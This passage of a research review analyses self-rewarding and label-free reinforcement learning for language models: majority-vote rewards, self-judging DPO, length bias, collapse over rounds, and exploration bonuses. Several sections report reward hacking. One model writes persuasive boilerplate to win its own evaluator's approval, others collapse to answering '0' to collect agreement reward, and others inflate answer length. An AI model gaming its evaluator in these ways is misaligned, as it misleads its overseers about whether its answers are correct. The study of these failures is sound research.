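Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, explain why majority voting usually does little damage when the most common answer to a problem is wrong. The vote rewards the mistake, which seems like it should make the model more certain of the answers it already favors. But training adds up the updates from a whole batch of problems and applies the total to one shared set of parameters. With 64 or more problems in a batch, a problem's own update accounted for less than 1% of the change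 in the model's output on that problem.

What matters, then, is whether the wrong labels push in a common direction. Let $B$ be the number of problems, $\varepsilon$ the share with a wrong majority, and $R$ the size of the misdirected part of the update relative to the answer-key update. Wilson and colleagues show that

$$R^2=\varepsilon\,\frac{s_e^2}{s_g^2}\cdot\frac{1+(\varepsilon B-1)\rho_e}{1+(B-1)\rho_g}.$$

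Here $s_g$ is the typical size of the correct update for one problem, and $\rho_g$ measures how closely the correct updates for different problems align. The symbols $s_e$ and $\rho_e$ are the same quantities for the errors.

Suppose 30% of the votes are wrong, errors and correct updates are equally large, and $\rho_g=0.02$. If the errors don't align with one another ($\rho_e=0$), $R$ falls from 0.22 with 256 problems to 0.08 with 2,560, because the errors partly cancel while the correct updates reinforce one another. If the errors align as well as the correct updates do ($\rho_e=0.02$), $R$ falls only from 0.35 to 0.31, so a larger batch hardly helps.

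On Qwen3-4B-Base, the errors from majority voting were about as unrelated to one another as the updates from a random reward, while the correct updates were 30 to 60 times more aligned with one another. As a result, training helped even on problems where the majority answer was wrong. In the first training batch, the majority-voting update was set to raise the chance of a correct answer on 82% of those problems.

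Wilson and colleagues then compared many kinds of reward on the same answers from Qwen3-1.7B-Base. The last column shows the estimated cosine between the average update from each reward and the average update from the answer key. A value of 1 means the two updates point in the same direction, though sampling error can push an estimate slightly above 1.

| Reward | Answers labelled wrongly | Cosine with answer-key update |
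|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 7.5% | 0.997 |
| Vote for the answer with the most confident solutions | 23.3% | 0.975 |
| Match with one randomly chosen solution | 18.9% | 0.961 |
| Separate reward model | – | 0.982 |
| Model's confidence, adjusted for length | – | 0.969 |
| Model's confidence, unadjusted | – | 0.902 |
| Answer key, about 20% of labels flipped at random | 20.4% | 1.011 |
| Answer key, about 20% of labels flipped by length | 20.4% | 0.287 |
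| Length of the answer | – | −0.415 |

The two rows with flipped labels contain the same number of mistakes, but random mistakes left the direction unchanged, while mistakes that followed a rule about length nearly destroyed it. Confidence is a less dependable signal than voting because it favours the same kind of answer on every problem. On two instruction-tuned Llama models, the cosine for length-adjusted confidence was only 0.76 to 0.79.

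Although votes give a good direction at each training step, they don't fully replace an answer key. After 20 steps on Qwen3-4B-Base, training with majority votes had raised pass@1 on MATH-500 by 23.7 points, and training with the answer key had raised it by 26.2. When the model answered each problem 64 times and only the most common answer was scored, the gains were 2.6 and 9.9 points. Voting therefore achieved about 90% of the answer key's gain in single answers but only about a quarter of its gain in the majority answer. The improvement from voting was mostly sharpening, meaning that the model became much more likely to give the answer it already favoured and only sometimes changed which answer that was.

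### Random rewards

A model should learn nothing from a random reward. Wilson and colleagues found that the update from a random reward had no consistent relationship with the update from the answer key at any batch size they measured. But they also cite a 2025 result from Shao and colleagues that Qwen models improve even with rewards unrelated to correctness.

The gradient measurements don't rule this out. They describe the update at the moment of sampling, before reinforcement learning's limits on update size take effect, so the benefit may come from later steps. It may also come from something particular to Qwen's earlier training.

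Whatever the cause, an improvement on a Qwen model is weak evidence that the labels it was trained on were informative. This problem affects much of the work on self-made rewards, including the training runs by Wilson and colleagues, which all used Qwen. It affects their gradient comparison less, because that also covers Llama models and compares gradient directions instead of scores. Fang and colleagues' Llama results are likewise more convincing than their Qwen results.

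### What a random judge would show

Neither Yuan and colleagues nor Wang and colleagues ran self-rewarding with a random judge. For this simple control, the developer would keep the same prompts and answer pairs but flip a coin to decide which answer in each pair is chosen.

In theory, choosing labels by coin flip should produce no improvement, because swapping the labels on a pair exactly reverses its update at the start of DPO. If a judge is right with probability $a$ and its mistakes are random, the average update is $2a-1$ times that from a perfect judge. Taking the pairwise accuracies from Yuan and colleagues at face value, this factor would be 0.30 without judging examples, 0.57 with them, and 0.63 after two rounds of self-training. The judging examples would therefore nearly double the average update, and the later rounds would increase it by about another tenth.

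If a model improved even when trained on random preferences, that part of the gain couldn't be attributed to the judge. It might come from using Claude 2 to decide when to stop training, since picking the best of several checkpoints that differ only by chance can look like progress. For DPO on chat, a Llama model would be a safer choice for this test than Qwen, which can improve at mathematics even with random rewards.

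A coin can't imitate a judge that makes systematic mistakes, such as preferring long or confident answers, and these mistakes don't cancel out. A second control would always choose the longer answer in each pair. If it achieved much of self-rewarding's raw win rate, then the judge's main contribution to that score would be a preference for longer answers. The length-controlled gain of 11 points in the experiments by Wang and colleagues suggests that the judge contributes more than this preference, but the 6B judge's similar result suggests that the additional contribution doesn't depend on the model judging itself.

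## What happens over repeated rounds

Gains are rarely equal from round to round. SPIN stops learning when the model's answers match the reference answers, and with rejection sampling using a self-judge, performance declined after two rounds on Llama 3.1 8B. Self-rewarding has no fixed target, so it has no built-in stopping point. In practice its improvement slows, and some related loops collapse if training goes on long enough.

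### Chosen and rejected answers grow alike

Both answers in a self-rewarding pair come from the same model, so as the model improves, its worst answers improve too. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini score the pairs from four rounds of training Llama 3.1 8B. The average score gap between chosen and rejected answers shrank by a factor of nine, and the model's internal representations of the two answers became more similar. The score gap may have shrunk partly because the five-point scale leaves little room for differences once most answers score near the top.

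The DPO gradient shows why similar answers teach less. For one pair it is

$$\nabla\ell_{\text{DPO}}=-\beta\,\big(1-\sigma(\beta[s(y_w)-s(y_l)])\big)\,\big(\nabla\log p_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla\log p_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big).$$

At the start of every round the model equals its frozen copy, so the first bracket is always ½. Any weakening must come from the second, which subtracts the direction that raises the rejected answer's probability from the direction that raises the chosen one's. Wang and colleagues prove that its size is at most

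$$K\,\lVert h_w-h_l\rVert,$$

where $h_w$ and $h_l$ are the representations of the two answers and $K$ is a finite number that depends on the pair. As the representations converge, the two directions cancel and the update shrinks towards zero, provided $K$ doesn't grow. The proof treats answers as points in a continuous space, which is an idealisation, since text is discrete.

The loop on Llama 3.1 8B kept improving despite the ninefold fall, with gains of 4.6, 3.7, 0.5 and 2.4 points in length-controlled win rate. Other models in the same experiments behaved differently:

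| Model | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 2.99 | 3.93 | 2.74 | 2.57 | 3.37 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 11.45 | 19.82 | 21.66 | 20.24 | 21.53 |
| Mistral 7B | 12.72 | 17.98 | 18.97 | 26.15 | 25.48 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 19.96 | 29.42 | 33.51 | 33.14 | 35.57 |

The smallest model hardly improved. Qwen made more than 80% of its gain in the first round, while Mistral made its largest gain in the third.

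The slowdown can happen without a changing self-judge. When a fixed model, Auto-J 6B, scored the answers instead, the 8B Llama gained 7.6 points in the first round and then 1.9, 1.5 and 1.3 in the next three. This pattern is consistent with the answers becoming more alike, but any loop that uses up its easy improvements first would also produce it.

There is also little sign that a self-judge improves over repeated rounds. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* reports how often the judge in its ordinary self-rewarding baseline agreed with GPT-4 on 170 fixed pairs of answers. Agreement was 51.5% before self-training and between 52.7% and 56.5% over the next four rounds. Chance agreement is 50%, and the margin of error with so few pairs is about 7.5 points.

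### Reusing the first model's worst answers

Wang and colleagues' repair, Temporal Self-Rewarding, takes the two answers from different versions of the model:

1. The current model and the original SFT model each write seven answers to a prompt, and the current model scores all 14.
2. The current model's best answer becomes the chosen one. The original model's worst answer becomes the rejected one, unless the current model wrote something that scored as low or lower.
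3. DPO on these pairs produces a temporary "future" model, which writes seven more answers. If the best of them beats the chosen answer, it takes its place.
4. The current model, not the temporary one, trains on the upgraded pairs and starts the next round.

Each round of the full method trains a model twice, so Wang and colleagues compared two rounds of it with four rounds of ordinary self-rewarding. They also ran four rounds of a version that used the old rejected answers but not the future model.

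| Method on Llama 3.1 8B | Rounds | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-rewarding | 4 | 19.92 | 19.69 | 8.8 |
| With old rejected answers | 4 | 25.73 | 29.06 | 13.4 |
| With old rejected and future chosen answers | 2 | 27.94 | 29.44 | 14.6 |

The old rejected answers alone account for 5.8 of the 8.0 points that the full method adds to the length-controlled win rate, and for nearly all of its gain in raw win rate. Early models' rejected answers are easy to store, so most of the benefit is available without training a second model each round.

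A wider gap also strengthens any bias the judge has. With Auto-J 13B as the judge, the second round of the full method raised the raw win rate from 31.3% to 35.4%, while the length-controlled rate fell from 26.6% to 19.9%. On Llama 3.2 3B, the full method finished with a raw win rate of 8.2%, against 3.4% for ordinary self-rewarding, but both had a length-controlled rate of 3.4%. In these two cases, the model seems mostly to have learned from the stronger signal to write longer responses.

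### Longer answers

In the original self-rewarding experiments on Llama 2 70B, the average AlpacaEval answer grew from 1,092 characters to 1,552 after one round and 2,552 after two. The raw win rate roughly doubled over the same two rounds. Those experiments predate the length-controlled score, so evidence of how much of such a gain remains after correcting for length has to come from later runs.

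On Llama 3.1 8B, four rounds of self-rewarding made answers 42% longer. The raw win rate rose by 13.7 points and the length-controlled rate by 11.2, so about four fifths of the gain remained after correcting for length. Answers from the model in the original self-rewarding paper grew by 134%, so the same correction might well have removed more of its gain.

*Meta-Rewarding* isolates the effect in a single round. Its self-rewarding baseline normally selects the shorter of two answers with similar scores. The table shows the results of changing the strength of this rule, $\rho$, in the fourth round only.

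| Model | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| After round 3 | 34.87 | 34.59 | 1,967 |
| Round 4, no length rule ($\rho=0$) | 34.68 | 36.11 | 2,063 |
| Round 4, $\rho=0.1$ | 35.49 | 35.37 | 2,005 |
| Round 4, $\rho=0.3$ | 35.83 | 31.95 | 1,806 |

Without the length rule, the raw win rate rises by 1.5 points in the fourth round, but the length-corrected win rate falls slightly. With the strongest rule, the raw win rate falls by 2.6 points and the corrected one rises by about one point. Differences this small could be noise, but a developer who looked only at the raw win rate would have chosen the version without the rule.

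### A theory of repeated self-rewarding

*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) offers a mathematical account of why several rounds should do better than one. In this theory, the reward is the log-probability that the model gives to its own answer, rather than a score from a judging prompt. Each round minimises the same squared loss as the preference-style algorithm in Huang and colleagues' sharpening theory.

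Let $y^*_T$ be the answer that the model finds most probable after $T$ rounds. The model "fails" on a prompt if it gives that answer a probability of $1-\delta$ or less. With $n$ pairs of answers per round, and leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the share of prompts on which it fails is at most

$$\frac{c^{-1/2}+q^{\,T-1}\,\kappa_0^{1/2}}{\gamma\,\delta\,n^{1/2}},\qquad\text{where } q=\big(1+\sqrt{nc}\big)^{-1/2}.$$

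Here $\kappa_0$ is the starting model's coverage coefficient, which is large if that model rarely writes its own top answer. The quantity $c$ is the lowest probability that any version of the model gives to its top answer on any prompt, and $\gamma$ is the smallest gap in log-probability between the top answer and the runner-up. The bound falls as $1/\sqrt n$ with more samples. The second term in the numerator, which reflects the starting model's influence, decays exponentially with the number of rounds.

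The proof assumes that the network can represent the ideal result of every round, that training finds the minimum of the loss, that $\beta$ is small, and that $c$ and $\gamma$ are positive. Suppose the starting model gives its top answer a probability of 1% on every prompt, no later version falls below that, and $n$ is 10,000. Then $\kappa_0$ is 100, $c$ is 0.01, and the numerator equals 20 after one round, 13.0 after two, 10.9 after three and 10.3 after four. Most of the improvement comes early, and the numerator then levels off at 10.

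Fu and colleagues' own definitions limit their conclusion that repeated rounds overcome a poor start. Because $c$ also covers the starting model, $\kappa_0$ can never exceed $1/c$. The second term in the numerator is therefore never larger than the first, so even endless rounds can at most halve the bound, as in the example.

The bound is also uninformative for long answers. If a model gives each token in a 200-token answer a probability of 90%, the whole answer has a probability of about one in 1.4 billion. With 5,000 pairs per round and $c$ at that level, the starting model's influence shrinks by only about 0.1% per round. The limit on the failure rate is then far above 100%, unless the margin $\gamma$ is enormous.

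The exponential decay matches published results only loosely. Fu and colleagues see a match because performance climbs early and then levels off, but the original self-rewarding model gained 5.4 points in its first round and 5.1 in its second, with no plateau yet. The self-rewarding baseline in *Meta-Rewarding* gained 1.5, 3.5, 4.5 and 0.6 points, so it improved fastest in the third round. Shrinking score gaps would also produce a plateau. More fundamentally, win rates measure how good the answers are, while the theory's failure rate measures only how strongly a model favours its own top answer, and would be zero for a model that replied "0" to every question with complete certainty.

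### When every answer becomes 0

In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained models with GRPO on 1,024 problems and rewarded each answer that matched the majority of 16 samples. Qwen2.5-3B improved at science questions for a while, then collapsed after about 500 steps. By step 846 it was ending solutions to unrelated problems with the same final answer, 0, and getting full reward because all its samples agreed.

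In one problem, the model had to explain how to prepare a sugar solution of a given strength. It correctly calculated that the solution needed 68.4 grams of sucrose, then gave 0 as its final answer. It could still do the chemistry, but training had led it to give a final answer that didn't follow from its reasoning.

Wrong labels alone don't explain the collapse. In another experiment, Rahman and colleagues replaced the correct answers to 70% of the training problems with the model's own most common wrong answers, sampled before training, and left the other 30% correct. Qwen models still improved at mathematics and science. Those labels stayed fixed during training, whereas a majority vote changes with the model, so the model can also earn more reward by making its samples agree on an easier answer.

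This is consistent with the favourable results for majority voting from Wilson and colleagues, whose comparison with an answer key on Qwen3-4B-Base covered only 20 training steps. Majority votes can give a useful training signal early on and still lead to collapse hundreds of steps later.

Results also depend on the starting model. Of the models Rahman and colleagues tried, only the mathematics-specialised Qwen avoided failure under majority voting, and every model collapsed when rewarded for confidence in its next tokens. The standard instruction-tuned Llama 3.2 3B failed under majority voting. The base version did learn from votes after SFT on 43,500 problems with full written reasoning, and it learned much more when it was trained on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text before that SFT.

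### Learning to win the evaluator's approval

A model can also learn to write answers that its own judgment wrongly accepts. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, however, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) found that a model's own judgment could guide it to more accurate answers. They had Qwen3-4B-Base solve GSM8K problems, then asked the same model, "Is the answer correct?" and used the log-probability of "Yes" as the reward. Accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, almost exactly as it did in a run that used the answer key.

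With further training, accuracy fell sharply while the reward kept rising. The solutions became formulaic. Some repeated the final answer over and over, and others included the claim that "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer". The model had learned to use wording that raised the probability of "Yes" whether or not the solution was right.

Changes in the evaluator during training don't seem to be the main cause of the collapse. A frozen copy of the starting model worked about as well as the evaluator that changed, and accuracy also peaked and then declined with two other frozen evaluators, SmolLM3 and Gemma 3. Averaging the verdicts of four different models made the reward smoother but didn't prevent the collapse, because the solver found phrases that most of them accepted.

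A little outside information helped far more. Rentschler and Roberts put the true answer in the evaluator's prompt for a random share of the training problems. When the share was 10%, accuracy stayed stable over the long run, and at 1% it declined only slightly. Persuasive wording presumably gets less reward on those problems, and the solver can't tell which ones they are.

### How much exploration prevents collapse

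Another remedy is to reward variety. Hwang and Hwang (2026), in *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, calculate how strong that reward has to be. Their simplest case is one problem with $n$ possible answers. The reward for an answer is the probability that another sample agrees with it, and a second force of strength $k$ pulls the model towards giving all answers equal probability.

If the leading answer has probability $M$ and the others share the rest equally, the two forces balance when

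$$k=\frac{n}{n-1}\,M(1-M).$$

The right-hand side is largest at $M=\tfrac12$, which gives the upper boundary in the table. The lower boundary is $1/n$. With ten possible answers, there are three regimes:

| Strength $k$ | Where training ends |
|---|---|
| Below 0.1 | One answer dominates |
| 0.1 to 0.278 | It depends on the start |
| Above 0.278 | All answers equally likely |

At $k=0.2$, for example, the balance points are 23.5% and 76.5%. A leading answer that starts above 23.5% grows until it reaches 76.5%, while one that starts below loses its lead. Preventing collapse early in training therefore takes less force than undoing it later.

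Developers can add a bonus for rare answers to the majority-vote reward. Suppose seven of eight samples agree. Each majority answer gets a reward of 1 plus a small bonus, $b\log(8/7)$, and the odd answer gets only a bonus, $b\log 8$. The odd answer earns more if $b\log 7>1$, so $b$ must exceed 0.514. This threshold applies if the bonus is added before GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. A bonus added afterwards has to be two to three times as large to have the same effect.

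Hwang and Hwang tested this with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on 128 MATH-500 problems, chosen so that the model's most common answer was wrong on half of them. They counted a problem as collapsed if one answer made up at least 95% of the samples. After 200 steps without a bonus, 66% to 79% of the problems they tracked had collapsed. With a bonus of $b=0.6$ before the division, at most 2% had collapsed. With the same bonus after the division, 62% to 77% had.

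| | Before training | No bonus | Bonus before the division |
|---|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 35.4% | 48.1% | 36.5% |
| pass@32 | – | 56.1% | 71.0% |
| Best of 32, picked by a separate reward model | 60.3% | 52.6% | 56.9% |

The bonus kept many more correct answers among the samples, but it lost nearly all of the gain in pass@1. Even when a separate model picked the best sample, the untrained model did better than either trained one. In the theory, exploration that treats all answers alike also can't overturn a wrong majority, because it preserves the order of the answers.

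The calculation treats each problem separately, so it can't fully describe a model that gives the same answer to everything. Hwang and Hwang saw a milder version of this in a multiple-choice test, where the answers to most questions converged on the same letter because the questions shared one set of trained parameters.

### Loops with an outside check

An answer key stays the same even when a model agrees with its own answers. The game-building model kept improving for three rounds when the game engine checked its projects. Outside checks don't prevent every loss, though, and an early study of older models documented several.

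Wu, Li and Liu (2024), in *Progress or Regress?*, trained Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B on common-sense, mathematics and programming problems with known answers. After a first round of SFT on the dataset's solutions, they compared repeated SFT on the model's correct samples, repeated DPO on pairs of correct and wrong samples, and alternating between the two. Pass@1 generally rose, then levelled off or slipped after four or five rounds. On GSM8K, Mistral went from 61.8% to 68.9% with SFT, 71.0% with DPO and 72.8% with alternating SFT and DPO.

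Over repeated rounds, Mistral's samples became more alike in wording, meaning and the equations they used, among both correct and wrong solutions. The later models also solved few problems that were beyond the first-round model's reach. Wu and colleagues took the test problems that a later model got right and the first-round model got wrong, then let the first-round model try each one up to 64 times. It solved nearly all of them. Lucky guesses will have helped on the multiple-choice questions, but the result suggests that most of the gain was in reliability.

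When models trained on GSM8K were tested on harder algebra questions from MATH, accuracy fell over the rounds with imitation and with the alternating loop, but rose with DPO. Wu and colleagues argue that DPO's gain came with a loss on hard problems, because the gap in accuracy between the easiest and hardest levels widened. But they measured that gap as a fraction of accuracy on the easiest level, so it can widen even when accuracy improves on both. For example, if accuracy rose from 40% to 50% on the easiest level and from 10% to 11% on the hardest, the gap would grow from 75% to 78%.

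Newer results suggest that a loop with an answer key can improve pass@1 without losing coverage. Rahman and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with GRPO on just eight problems. By the time its training reward levelled off, pass@1 on MATH-500 had risen by 29.7 points and pass@16 by 2.6. Varied reasoning was a poor predictor of which models would learn. Llama 3.2 3B kept more varied reasoning on its eight training problems than the Qwen models did, but it improved less on new ones. Much of its reasoning didn't support the correct answers it gave, which suggests that it had memorised them.
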